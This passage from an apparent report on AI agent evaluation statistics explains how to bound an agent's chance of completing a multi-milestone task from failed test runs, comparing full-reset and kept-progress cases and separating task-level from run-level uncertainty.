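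Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to Phuong and colleagues' 2024 results, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues calculated a Bayesian upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in a single complete trial. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

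Under full reset, the formula allows 169 attempts, because 166 × 0.088⁴ is just under 1%. A computer-assisted proof raises this to 185, because a new sequence can begin only after the previous one has failed, while the formula counts every possible starting point. If the agent keeps its progress, the same test results allow only ten attempts. With 169 attempts and an 8.8% chance at each milestone, such an agent would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time.

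The allowed number of attempts changes greatly with the details of the test:

| Milestones | Failures at each | Highest acceptable risk | Attempts, full reset | Attempts, progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

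Doubling the number of test failures from 10 to 20 allows 14 times as many attempts under full reset, but only about twice as many if the agent keeps its progress. This difference grows with the number of attempts. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts on four milestones, an evaluator needs about 1,200 test failures under full reset and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

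Many tasks lie between these two cases because the agent can save its work at some milestones but not at others. Suppose it has to pass three milestones in a row before its progress is saved, and then one more. With enough attempts, an agent that gets past the first three will almost certainly pass the last, so the evaluator should use nearly all the tests on the first three. An agent that can save files and read its own notes usually keeps some progress, so a limit that assumes a full reset could seriously understate its chance of success.

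### Whether the tests cap the real success rates

All these attempt limits depend on the transport assumption, which can fail even when the average rate is capped. An agent that remembers its failures may do better on its fiftieth attempt than on its first, and ten fresh runs from a prepared state cannot show this. Help from a user could have the same effect.

If the assumption is even modestly wrong, the allowed number of attempts falls greatly. In the example with ten failures at each of four milestones, the calculation used success rates of 8.8%. If the real rates could be twice that, the limit would fall from 169 attempts to 13 for full reset and from ten to five for kept progress.

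The assumption is hardest to check when the agent has failed every test, because it has produced no states of its own for the evaluator to test from. The evaluator can build prepared states from several different solutions, or let the agent keep notes over a long series of attempts at one milestone. If the agent then starts to succeed, the original limit is unreliable. Further failures would make the assumption more plausible but could not rule out a state in which the agent does better. The calculation also leaves out other routes to the goal, which Højmark and colleagues found to be common in their tasks.

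Engineers face a similar problem when a safety system's tests don't match its real use. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate confidence bounds on the probability of failure when some kinds of emergency are more common in operation than in the tests. An evaluator of AI agents usually can't make this correction, because nobody knows which states the agent would reach in real use or how often.

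### One task or a population of tasks

Repeated runs of one task show how reliably an agent does that task. They provide much less information about other tasks, even similar ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* separates these two kinds of uncertainty. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a larger population and runs each one N times, the variance of the average success rate, as an estimate for the population, is

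(τ² + *w*/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks. Adding tasks reduces both terms, while running each task more times reduces only the second.

The framework's example simulates 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The true success rates are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the observed average is 0.48. The average has a standard error of 0.020 as an estimate for these 20 tasks alone, and 0.073 as an estimate for the whole population of tasks. Unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would reduce the population standard error only to about 0.071.

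Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value for the population. The 0.025 would be right if the evaluator had run 400 different tasks once each. Adding tasks is therefore better than repeating old ones for predicting performance on new tasks, provided the added tasks are representative. If the evaluator has chosen unusually easy tasks, more runs cannot correct the resulting overestimate.

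The same distinction applies to steps. Suppose the 500 trials behind the step rate of 0.99 were 20 trials of each of 25 steps, and all five failures occurred at one step. That step's success rate is 0.75, and the other 24 had no failures. If the long task consists of the same 25 steps repeated, the standard error of the average step rate is about 0.004. If it consists of 100 new steps of the same general kind, the standard error is 0.010, because the evaluator has seen only one difficult step and doesn't know how common such steps are.

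Even a step that succeeds in all 20 trials could have a failure rate as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. The average of 0.99 also doesn't show the difficult step's success rate of 0.75, a problem that an average could also have in the Towers of Hanoi. If the task uses that step ten times, the repetitions are independent and the measured rate is correct, the whole task's success rate is at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.
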